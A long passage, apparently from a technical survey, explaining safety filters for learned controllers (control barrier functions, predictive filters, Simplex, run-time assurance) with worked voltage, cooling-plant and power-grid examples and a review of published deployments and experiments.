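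Suppose the voltage is 1.03, and each unit of additional reactive power raises it by 0.02. The controller proposes to add 1 unit. This would take the voltage to exactly 1.05 and use up the whole margin of 0.02. With γ = 0.5, a margin of at least 0.01 has to remain, so the command u must satisfy

0.02 − 0.02u ≥ 0.01, which gives u ≤ 0.5.

The filter therefore cuts the command to 0.5 units, and the voltage rises to 1.04. If the controller keeps commanding one more unit, the filter allows 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. The voltage gets closer to 1.05 each time without passing it.

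When several devices affect the same voltage, the filter divides the correction between them. Suppose a second inverter raises the voltage by 0.01 per unit, and the controller proposes 1 unit for each inverter. The filter finds the pair (u₁, u₂) closest to (1, 1) that satisfies 0.02u₁ + 0.01u₂ ≤ 0.01, which is 0.2 units for the first inverter and 0.6 for the second. It cuts the first command more because that inverter has more effect on the voltage, which keeps the pair as close as possible to the proposed commands.

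The guarantee follows directly from the rule. If the margin starts at zero or above and each step leaves at least a fixed fraction of it, the margin never becomes negative. This holds under three conditions:

1. **The model and the measurements are correct.** In the example, the filter assumes that each unit adds 0.02. If it really adds 0.05, the "safe" command of 0.5 units takes the voltage to 1.055. The halving rule does leave some room for error, since the limit holds as long as the true effect is at most twice the modelled one. A smaller γ would tolerate a larger error, but the controller could then use less of the permitted range in each step.

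2. **Disturbances stay within a known bound.** Suppose that rising solar output can add up to 0.005 to the voltage in each step. The filter has to subtract this from the margin in advance, and the permitted command at 1.03 falls from 0.5 to 0.25 units. The bound has to cover the worst case, so on most days the filter will be stricter than necessary.

3. **A permitted command exists at every step.** A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, in every state with a non-negative margin, the equipment can carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule. The states with a non-negative margin then all lie in the recoverable set.

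The third condition is usually the hardest to meet, and designers settle for a function that covers only part of the recoverable set. Könighofer and colleagues describe an approach using only *affine* barrier functions, which are weighted sums of the state variables plus a constant. These are easy to compute but must be overly conservative to be safe.

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) applies the method to transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that supply the feeders. Its barrier function for voltage, h = (V − V_min)(V_max − V), is positive between the two limits and zero at each. A similar function keeps the frequency within its band. The filter changes an existing controller's command as little as necessary, and the controller need not be a learned one.

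Their work also shows how many assumptions a theorem about a real grid needs. The operator's command typically passes through several other controllers before it changes a voltage, so it has no effect on the margin at first. The condition therefore has to limit both how fast the margin shrinks and how fast that rate changes, and possibly higher-order rates of change. This requires bounds on how abruptly loads and renewable generation can change. The proof covers smooth operation between switching events, but not equipment suddenly hitting a hard limit. As an additional check, Albustami and colleagues compute in advance an envelope containing every state the filtered grid could reach under the assumed disturbances. They did this for two standard test grids, the larger with 39 buses.

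### When no command satisfies the condition

Suppose the feeder voltage has reached 1.046, leaving a margin of 0.004, and solar output can again add up to 0.005 per step. Half the margin, 0.002, must remain even in the worst case, so the inverters must absorb at least 0.15 more units of reactive power. But they are almost at full capacity and can absorb only 0.1 more. No available command meets the condition, so the optimisation has no solution.

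The problem can be infeasible even when the next step would be safe. Absorbing the remaining 0.1 units would keep the voltage within its limit, with a margin of 0.001 in the worst case. One step later, however, the inverters would have no reserve left, and the voltage could rise to 1.054. The mistake was choosing h = 1.05 − V, which measures only the voltage. A valid barrier function would also have to account for the reactive power still in reserve and make the filter intervene while enough remained.

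The usual remedy is to add a *slack variable*, which allows the filter to violate the condition at a high penalty. The optimisation then has a solution as long as the equipment's limits leave some command available, and it returns a command that comes close to satisfying the condition. However, the original guarantee no longer holds. Albustami and colleagues replace it with a weaker one by calculating how far the slack can let the system move beyond its safe set. They also give an exact test of whether any command within the equipment's limits satisfies a given condition, so that the software can detect when none does and use a fallback.

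Other studies also found that correction can fail when commands cannot be adjusted far enough. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), controllers trained separately on their own local voltages exceeded the limits when they operated together. Exchanging their intended commands and adjusting them jointly solved the problem, but coordination failed when the researchers scaled the adjustments to less than about half their original size. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) found that local filters on a simulated 39-bus grid kept the frequency within bounds, but could fail if they reacted too slowly or the inverters reached their maximum power.

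A correcting layer that only approximates the optimisation may also return a command that violates the limits, even when a suitable command exists. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites a layer whose largest voltage violation was 0.0104 per unit, about a fifth of the distance between the nominal voltage and either limit. The review concludes that such a layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback, such as a conventional solver that takes over for difficult inputs.

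A filter can also keep a system safe while stopping it from doing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several papers on unwanted equilibria, states where the filtered system settles even though the original controller was steering it elsewhere. This is the liveness problem again, because the condition on h limits how the system may move but does not require it to reach its target.

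### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter*, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger described in the journal *Automatica* in 2021, doesn't need a barrier function that covers the whole operating range. It needs only a small set of states, T, in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter releases a command only if it can find a backup plan that leads from the resulting state into T without breaking any limits on the way. At each step it solves

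```
minimise    ‖u(0) − u_proposed‖
subject to  x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i))   for i = 0, …, N−1
            all states and commands in the plan within their limits
            x(N) in T
```

where x(0) is the present state, f is the model, and N is the length of the plan. The filter sends only the first command, u(0), to the equipment. It stores the others and computes a new plan at the next step.

Suppose the controller can raise or lower the feeder's reactive power by up to 1 unit per step, and T contains the voltages from 1.00 to 1.03. At 1.03, the proposed increase of 1 unit takes the voltage to 1.05, which is still permitted, and lowering the reactive power by 1 unit in the next step brings it back to 1.03. Because this backup plan exists, the filter allows the full unit, whereas the barrier function cut it in half. If solar output may add 0.005 to the voltage per step, the filter reduces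 the command to 0.75 units, because a larger increase could push the voltage above 1.05 before the backup plan begins. From 1.05, the plan then takes up to two steps to return the voltage to T.

After the filter finds a valid plan and sends its first command, the rest of the plan remains valid, and the simple controller for T can extend it by one step. If the model is exact and T is chosen correctly, a valid plan at the start therefore guarantees one at every later step. Disturbances make the actual state differ from the predicted one, so the designer must bound the difference and tighten the limits inside the plan to allow for it.

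The stored plan is also the fallback if the solver fails or takes too long. The equipment follows that plan and then the controller for T. But if the optimisation has no solution because a disturbance was larger than assumed, the stored plan may no longer be safe. The filter also needs more computation than one based on a barrier function, because it optimises a whole sequence of commands at every step.

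Simulating one fixed backup controller needs less computation than searching for a plan. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses this method for a pendulum that has to stay within about one radian of upright. The filter first simulates the proposed command for one step. If the result is within the limit, it then simulates the backup controller from there for up to 100 steps, or 5 seconds. If the pendulum would cross the limit at any point, the filter rejects the command. This method is easier to set up than a barrier function, but it may reject commands that a better backup controller could have recovered from.

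### The Simplex architecture

When the filter in the pendulum experiment rejects a command, it hands control to the backup controller instead of looking for a similar command. This arrangement follows the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001 as a way to use complex software whose correctness nobody can prove. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The module has to switch while the simple controller can still recover the system, so it must store or compute the states from which recovery is possible.

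If the voltage is 1.04 and the learned controller proposes adding another 1 unit of reactive power, the voltage would rise to 1.06. The barrier function with γ = 0.5 reduces the command to 0.25 units, whereas a Simplex module rejects it and lets the simple controller act. If the simple controller always lowers reactive power by 1 unit near the limit, the voltage drops to 1.02. This is safe, but it is nearly the opposite of the change the learned controller proposed.

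In return, Simplex doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem that may have no solution, and the engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch. The guarantee holds only if the simple controller can recover from every state in which the module may hand over control, under all the disturbances considered. The module must also check often enough that the system cannot become unrecoverable between checks. If the model is wrong about which states are recoverable, the module may switch too late.

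Hamilton and colleagues call these methods *run-time assurance* (RTA). They distinguish *explicit* methods, which use a set of recoverable states worked out in advance, from *implicit* methods, which find these states by simulating a backup controller during operation. Both kinds can be used in a filter that makes the smallest correction or in one that switches to the backup.

### Does the controller come to depend on the filter?

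As with the water-tank shield, a controller that trains with a filter may never learn to avoid the commands that the filter corrects. Hamilton and colleagues tested whether agents come to depend on the filter in this way. They trained 880 agents with different filters, learning algorithms and penalties, then evaluated them with the filter on and off.

In one task, a spacecraft had to dock with another without approaching too fast. The table gives the share of successful runs for one learning algorithm and an implicit Simplex filter, averaged over ten agents per row.

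| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Dependence on the filter was common in two-dimensional docking and absent in the pendulum task. It also varied between agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. Agents trained without a filter, and penalised for actual violations, were consistently among the best in tests without one, but they had to commit those violations during training to learn from them. Among the filters, explicit Simplex gave the best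 results. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to its intervening only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more than a filter that uses small corrections to steer it away from the limits earlier.

More recent experiments found stronger dependence on the safety mechanism. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated quadrotor learned to fly loops below a ceiling while a filter replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. When the researchers removed the filter after training, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in every test flight. In one variant of a pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety mechanism intervened in 80.6% of steps, in effect taking over the task, and the system behaved like a conventional controller.

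Adding the filter only after training avoids this dependence but can reduce performance. The quadrotor was safe in every flight with a filter added after training, but it had to train with the filter to learn to fly well within the limits. Training with the filter probably helps because the controller learns how its commands will be changed, instead of making plans that the filter later disrupts. Bloem and colleagues found the opposite in simulated car platoons, which earned more reward when the shield was added only after training. Such comparisons deserve some caution, because almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared when Hamilton and colleagues repeated earlier studies and removed inconsistencies, such as easier starting conditions for the agents with a safety method.

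The evidence for feeders is thinner. Nguyen and Choi penalise the controller in training for the distance between its command and the corrected one, which should discourage it from depending on the filter, but they do not report a test with the filter removed. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, design their correction so that the controller can eventually work without it. During training on a simulated 13-node feeder, software that imitates a human operator uses a power-flow simulation to predict the effect of each command. If a voltage would leave its range, the software first tries switching a capacitor bank, then changing a battery's reactive power, and finally changing the battery's active power. It estimates the size of each battery correction by dividing the voltage error by the effect of one unit,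 much as in the example above. The training also moves the controller's own choices towards the corrected commands.

Akter and Nazaripouya report less severe voltage violations and lower losses than with the methods they used for comparison. Violations still occur, however, so an operator who wants a guarantee against them still needs a filter in operation. If the filter fails or needs maintenance, the operator has to replace the learned controller with a conventional voltage controller.

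## Cooling plants run by Google and DeepMind's controllers

Learned controllers have run real cooling plants for months at a time, whereas the voltage filters described above corrected commands on simulated feeders. The checks on the cooling controllers' commands have weaker guarantees than those filters. Cooling suits such trials because temperatures change slowly, which leaves time to check each command, and because operators tolerate small violations of some limits.

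In a typical plant for a large building, chilled water circulates through the rooms and absorbs heat. Machines called chillers move the heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors, mostly by evaporation. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a building management system that picks the set points, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, and local controllers that hold them. The learned controllers at Google and in the later DeepMind trials took over choosing the set points and left the local controllers in place.

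### Google's data centres in 2018

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, which human operators vetted and carried out. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

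Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies a list of safety constraints written by the operators. It sends those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

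Gamble and Gao call this *two-layer verification*. The local check still works if the cloud software has a fault, and the on-site operators keep control of the final limits. The local check helps less against errors that both layers share. If both lists omit the same limit, or both checks use the same faulty sensor, both layers will pass the same bad command.

Two-layer verification is one of eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list. The software also estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and drops those with low confidence. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication, and the system is continuously monitored for violated constraints. After a violation, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer so that the settings don't jump. Conventional rules take over whenever the AI is switched off, and a human operator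 can override the AI at any time. The monitoring and failover act only after a limit has been crossed, so Google evidently did not count on two-layer verification to prevent every violation.

Google reported that the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch than the plants had used before, and about 30% less after nine months. This comparison with past performance cannot separate the controller's effect from other changes in the plants. Gamble and Gao say that Google gave up some savings by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. They do not say how many commands the local check rejected or how often the plants broke a limit, so readers cannot judge from the announcement how well the checks worked.

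The 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 recommendations is still widely quoted. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised this figure in 2018 because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it.

### Two commercial buildings in 2022

Far more detail is available about a later system, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). Luo and colleagues tested it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, at two sites. One was a chiller plant serving several buildings at a university, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count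 Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have used predictive control instead, but the checks work the same way in either case.

The controller used 50 measurements to set 12 values every five minutes. The values included the water temperature for each chiller, between 40 and 52°F (4 to 11°C), the flow of water to the cooling towers, and the number of pumps in use. The controller had to satisfy 59 action constraints, such as "set chiller 1 to at most 42°F", and 24 state constraints, such as "the supply water must not exceed 45°F in the next 15 minutes".

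It chose each command in four steps:

1. It generated combinations of settings one value at a time, dropping any that broke an action constraint. Without the constraints, even a coarse grid would have about 10 million combinations. With them, about 100,000 remained.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor would reach in the next 15 minutes.
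3. It removed every combination for which a pessimistic estimate broke a state constraint.
4. It ranked the rest by predicted energy use and normally picked the best one. In 5% of cases it picked a promising but less certain one, to gather data. This exploratory choice also came from the combinations that had passed the filter.

For an upper limit u, the pessimistic estimate in the third step has to satisfy

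μ + α · σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α is a safety factor, which Luo and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the estimate is 44.9 and the combination passes. If it is 0.6, the estimate is 45.2 and the controller drops it.

The margin therefore grows when the networks' predictions differ, which usually happens in situations with little training data. But all ten networks have the same structure and training data, so their predictions can also be similar but wrong, and the margin is then too small. Nguyen and Choi's voltage filter had a firmer basis for its margins because it derived them from samples of the model's actual errors.

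### What was guaranteed and what was predicted

The controller could guarantee the action constraints. A command that broke one never left the software, provided that someone had entered the rule correctly.

The state constraints held only if the networks' predictions were correct. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee limits on future sensor readings, since the weather and other random influences also affect them. They could not treat the limits as soft preferences either, because getting the facility managers to assign a penalty to each violation proved very hard.

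The 15-minute prediction was also too short for deciding when to switch off a chiller. To limit wear, each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so the controller would have had to predict whether the others could carry the load for that long. The locked valve in the water tank poses the same problem. A shield would solve it, but would need a model of the plant, which Luo and colleagues did not have. Instead, they set the number of chillers with rules based on expert advice and past data, and left only the other settings to the networks.

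The building management system checked each command again on arrival and could change it. Trane's conventional controller ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the learned one broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted command. Either company could also switch the learned controller off by hand. The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, except that nobody had proved that the conventional controller could recover from every state in which it might take over.

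### A model that ignored the commands

During development, Luo and colleagues found that the networks often ignored the proposed commands and based their predictions only on the plant's present state. The conventional controller follows fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed in the training records, and the networks could not learn the effects of changing them. Their predictions still matched the records well.

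If a model predicts the same temperature for every command, a validator that relies on it will either pass all of them or reject all of them. The model's average prediction error, the usual measure of its quality, can be low despite this problem.

Luo and colleagues therefore tested the networks on relationships that engineers already knew. For example, they took a recorded situation with two chillers running, changed the number to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. They used the combined score on a few dozen such relationships as the main criterion for deploying a new model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes recent work on buildings and plants that similarly uses physics-based checks to test whether a prediction moves in the right direction.

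To fix the networks, the researchers gave each one fewer inputs, including the settings that directly affected its prediction. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. They improved on this only when the researchers discarded the conventional controller's records, which outnumbered the learned controller's by about ten to one. A plant operator with years of records may therefore have very little data suitable for training a validator.

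### Rules that nobody had written down

The facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every rule in advance, let alone as mathematical inequalities. Luo and colleagues worked with them and Trane to write the list for this controller. Some rules were complicated. One temperature limit was a nested formula of minima and maxima with six inputs, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

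The resulting constraints were often too strict, which became apparent in three ways.

In some control cycles, the rules together excluded every possible command, although each rule was reasonable by itself. In a made-up example, one rule might require at least two chillers above a certain load, another might require water of at least 44°F when two are running, and a third might cap the water at 43°F at that load. The conflict appears only when the load gets that high. The fallback kept the plant running, but engineers had to work out which rules conflicted and ask Trane which ones it needed.

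In other cases, the conventional controller took actions that the learned controller's predictions favoured but that it was not allowed to take. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and relaxed several constraints as a result. This is a practical way to look for false blocks, since a plant usually has records of commands that caused no trouble. An engineer still has to decide whether the rule is too strict or the old practice was careless.

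Some state constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. If an established controller regularly exceeds a limit, the managers probably do not run the building by that limit. Trane helped to correct these constraints as well.

None of these errors let an unsafe command through, but a forgotten rule would have. A forgotten rule is also harder to find, because it produces neither an empty list nor a blocked command. Comparing the two controllers helps only if an engineer happens to notice the learned one behaving oddly.

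### Sensor drift

A validator's limits apply to sensor readings, which can differ from the true values. Temperature readings in the plants drifted slowly, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Luo and colleagues also found sensors stuck at one value and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. The software filled short gaps in the data with an earlier reading.

In one case, the learned controller compensated for a disagreement between two sensors that should have agreed. The constraint capped the supply water at 45°F, as measured in the common pipe. Each chiller regulated itself by its own sensor, which in one instance read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the pipe sensor measured as 43°F. The controller learned this difference from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly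 45°F.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and by the terms of the constraint it was. But the difference alone doesn't show which sensor was wrong. If the pipe sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was actually 47°F, and the controller had used up a safety margin that the conventional controller had left by accident. Recalibration is another risk. If someone corrected the chiller's sensor overnight, a setting of 47°F would produce 47°F water the next morning, but the networks could keep predicting from the old relationship for some time. They were retrained daily on all the data collected so far, and one day adds only about 300 samples to the roughly 10,000 from each earlier month. The validator would not catch the error in advance, because its predictions come from the same networks.

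### Results of the alternating-day test

To compare the controllers fairly, Luo and colleagues switched between them every day for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Since Trane's controllers had been tuned before the test, the researchers expect larger savings in an average plant. The advantage shrank in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs close to capacity and there is little to optimise.

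Luo and colleagues write that the learned controller respected the managers' constraints, but their more detailed results show that at one site it satisfied the state constraints only most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Part of the shortfall came from limits that were too tight for either controller to meet. The test suggests that a learned controller with a predictive filter can be about as reliable as a conventional one. It doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the trials were too short to run a version without it.

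### Cooling control since 2022

Several later systems build safety into training instead of checking each command. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024) describes a policy that has set the airflow at one of Meta's data-centre regions since 2021. Meta trained it in a physics-based simulator so that it could learn about unusual weather without putting servers at risk. Meta reports that the policy cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and always kept temperatures within specification. At the time of the paper, the company was extending the method to other data centres.

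*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough published trial in a working data centre. The controller ran air-cooling units in two server rooms in China for over 2,000 hours during 2024. It learned entirely from past records, without a simulator or trial and error on the equipment. The data centre's operator first let it control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all 11. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21% and no violations of the safety limits.

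The savings cover only the air-cooling units. The controller ran the fans more slowly but opened the cold-water valves slightly further, which may have shifted a little of the work to the chillers outside the room.

The absence of violations does not guarantee that the controller will always respect the temperature limit. The reward represents the limit as a smoothly rising penalty, which a large enough energy saving could outweigh. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above. Occasional failures also remain possible after 2,000 hours without a violation. If violations occurred at random once every 670 hours on average, or about 13 times a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. In a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit, this controller also recorded no violations, while two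 other learning methods kept energy use low but let the air get too warm.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) also puts its constraints in the reward, but ranks them. Experts set the order of the hard constraints, and the controller receives a large penalty until it has met each one. Energy use counts last. This makes it harder for the controller to learn to trade safety for energy savings, but it does not block unsafe commands after training.

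Checking commands separately seems to work better than penalizing violations in the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites a controller that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its commands corrected before execution. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than those that relied on reward penalties, though the imitation may account for some of the difference. The review also finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms, and that some controllers got worse in the field as conditions changed.

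The data-centre company Equinix uses a check much like the second layer in Google's design. In Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026), every recommendation from the AI model passes through a gateway, which translates it into a format the local equipment can use. If a recommendation would take the site outside its safe operating range, the gateway withholds it and reports the rejection to the model, so the model learns to avoid similar recommendations. Combining translation and checking in one component also helps with complete mediation, because a recommendation that bypassed the gateway would reach the equipment in the wrong format.

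For liquid-cooled systems, *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes developing such checks in simulation first. The controller would then run in *shadow mode* in a real data centre. It would compute commands from live readings, but the software would only record the commands for comparison with the existing controller. After that, it would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal false blocks and empty sets of permitted commands at no risk, but it cannot show whether the predictions for untried commands are right, because the plant never carries them out.

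Uptime Institute (2025), which inspects and rates data centres, lists Google's five-minute control among the systems in live use. But in an Uptime survey of more than 600 data-centre operators, reported by IEEE Spectrum, only about a third said they would trust an AI system to control equipment, and 14% would trust one to change equipment configurations. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) also warns that published savings figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

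## Simulating grid commands before release: two power-grid experiments

Engineers can calculate most of a power grid's response to a command, whereas the cooling controllers had to learn a plant's response from records. Given the loads, generators and connected lines, the flows on a grid follow known equations. A validator can therefore try each command on a model of the grid and release it only if the predicted flows stay within their limits. Two experiments from 2026 tested this kind of *forward-simulation check*, one on a learned policy and the other on commands like those a language-model agent might issue.

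### DC power flow and a three-bus example

The exact equations for an alternating-current (AC) grid are nonlinear. *DC power flow* is a linear approximation that takes its name from its resemblance to the equations of a direct-current circuit, although it describes an AC grid. As *GridForge* (2026) sets out, it assumes that the lines have negligible resistance, that all voltages are near their nominal values, and that the voltage angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly. The angle θ at a bus measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. Power flows from the larger angle to the smaller one:

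```
flow from bus i to bus j = (θi − θj) / x
```

Here x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The power entering each bus must also equal the power leaving it. Together these conditions give linear equations that software solves almost instantly.

Suppose three buses form a triangle of identical lines, each rated at 80 megawatts (MW), and a generator at bus 1 sends 75 MW to customers at bus 3. The power splits between the direct line and the detour through bus 2. The direct line has the whole voltage angle difference between buses 1 and 3 across it, while each of the two detour lines has only half, so the direct line carries 50 MW and the detour carries 25 MW.

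A controller now proposes to open the direct line. The validator removes that line from its model and solves the equations again. All 75 MW now flow through the detour, which is rated for 80 MW, so the validator accepts the command.

If the true rating is 20% lower, at 64 MW, the accepted command loads both detour lines to 117% of that rating. A 20% safety margin would have prevented this by making the validator refuse any flow above 64 MW. But if the rating really is 80 MW, the same margin blocks a safe command.

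In this example, a check of the predicted flows also misses a loss of redundancy. Before the switching, the triangle could lose any one line and still deliver 75 MW, but afterwards the loss of either remaining line cuts off bus 3. To enforce the N-1 criterion, which the German grid failed to meet in 2006, the validator would also have to simulate every further outage. Neither experiment included this step.

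### A learned policy on Grid2Op

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained controllers on Grid2Op, a research simulator for developing and comparing grid controllers. The simulator computes AC power flows and disconnects overloaded lines, so a bad command can start a cascade. An episode lasts up to 200 steps and ends early if the grid collapses.

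The validator simulates each proposed action one step ahead. It computes every line's loading ρ, the flow as a fraction of the line's limit, and rejects the action if any ρ exceeds 1. Malik calls this validator a shield, although it uses simulation instead of a precomputed table.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on what the validator does after refusing an action. In the main text, it searches a small set of alternatives for the permitted action that differs from the proposal in the fewest controls. In the appendix, it does nothing instead, and it already refuses actions at a predicted loading of 0.98. The appendix also limits the controller to disconnecting a single line or doing nothing, whereas the main text also lists reconnection and changes in generation.

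Malik compared an ordinary learned policy with a two-level controller, whose upper level chooses from a predefined list of changes to the network's connections. The table gives the results on a 14-bus grid. In the outage tests, a line failed at the start of each episode.

| Test | Controller | Episodes | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Refusals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
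| Normal operation | Learned, no check | 30 | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal operation | Learned, with check | 30 | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| Normal operation | Random actions, with check | 30 | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| Line outage | Learned, no check | 20 | 50.4 | 1.21 | – |
| Line outage | Learned, with check | 20 | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Two-level, with check | 20 | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

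The check helped the learned policy survive about three times as long after an outage. The two-level controller did even better, but the check can explain little of that gain because it intervened only about once every four episodes. The restricted list of actions probably mattered more. Malik did not run the two-level controller without the check in this test, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

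Malik then moved controllers trained on the 14-bus grid to other grids without retraining. On one unseen grid, the controller lasted 190.2 steps on average over 20 episodes, with a peak loading of 0.84. On a large grid with 59 lines, every version survived all 200 steps, including the learned policy without a check, so survival there doesn't show whether checking helps. Peak loading is a little more informative, because the check lowered it from 0.98 to 0.87 for the two-level controller, but the plain learned policy reached only 0.88 without a check. These large-grid figures apparently come from five episodes, the paper's default.

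### Is safety a "runtime invariant"?

Malik claims that the architecture enforces safety as a "runtime invariant", however good or bad the policy is. An invariant is a condition that always holds, so no run with the check should end in a collapse or overload a line.

The results contradict this. In normal operation, the checked policy survived 187.6 of 200 steps on average, so at least some of its runs collapsed. After an outage, its peak loading averaged 14% above the limit. The two-level controller stayed well below the limit in the same test, so the outages themselves do not explain the overload. The quality of the policy also mattered a great deal, since random actions with the same check lasted only 102 steps.

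One reason is that a one-step check does not guarantee a safe command at the next step. In the three-bus example, suppose the validator allows the direct line to be opened, and demand at bus 3 then rises from 75 to 85 MW, overloading the detour. Reconnecting the direct line would solve the problem, but a controller limited to the actions in Malik's appendix cannot do that. It can only leave the overload in place or disconnect another line, which cuts off bus 3. The grid was still within its limits after the first command, but it was no longer in the recoverable set.

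The check also has to simulate the next step without knowing exactly how demand will change or which line will fail. Malik recommends that future work look several steps ahead, particularly for overloads that take time to spread, but says one step is enough to prevent immediate violations.

### Looking five steps ahead

*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) describes a controller that compares possible commands over five steps, also on a 14-bus Grid2Op grid. After one or two lines have failed, a neural network predicts what will happen if the controller does nothing, changes the generators' output or reconnects a line. The controller carries out the best option, observes the result and repeats the comparison.

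To train the network, Liu and Tian restarted the simulator from 2,860 stressed states and tried eight actions from each. The eight runs from each state had the same demand and original fault, so any difference in the outcome came from the action. This avoids the problem Luo and colleagues had with cooling plants, where the networks learned to ignore the commands because the records contained so few variations.

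Of 90 test episodes, 53.3% ended in failure with no action and 12.2% with the controller. Replacing the neural network with the true simulator lowered the failure rate to 11.1%. Five episodes ended during the original outage, before any controller could act. The other failures with the true simulator must have come from the short list of actions or the limited look-ahead, since the predictions were correct. Liu and Tian did not test a one-step version, so the effect of the four additional steps is unknown.

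One episode shows why a validator should not always fall back on doing nothing. A line was at 180% of its limit, and the controller had eight options. Doing nothing led to a cascade, as did all six changes in generation. Reconnecting line 17 lowered the peak loading to 87%. A validator that rejected the reconnection and left the grid unchanged would have caused a cascade.

The neural network would have led a validator to make that mistake. It predicted a peak loading of 173% for the reconnection, twice the true value, and between 175% and 177% for the other options. The controller still made the right choice because it only had to pick the option with the lowest prediction. A validator that compared each prediction with a limit of 100% would have refused all eight options. A model can therefore be good enough for ranking commands but not for deciding whether to release one.

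### TwinGridShield

The language-model validator introduced earlier, TwinGridShield, uses DC power flow. Rafy gives the agent no direct access to the equipment. It can only submit one of four commands:

| Command | Parameters | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch | generator, output in MW | generator and line limits |
| Open branch | line number | a solution exists, no part is cut off, line limits |
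| Shed load | bus, fraction to disconnect | limits on total and critical load shed |
| No operation | none | present state is within limits |

After a schema check, the validator applies the command to a copy of the grid's estimated state and solves the power-flow equations. It releases the command only if the predicted state lies in the safe set S described earlier. It also rejects the command if the equations have no solution.

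Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, under the assumptions already mentioned: every request passes through the validator, the equipment executes only released commands, and the model exactly predicts every quantity used to define S. The validator releases a command only if the predicted state lies in S, and because the model is exact, the real state then lies in S too. Complete mediation ensures that no command reaches the equipment without passing this check.

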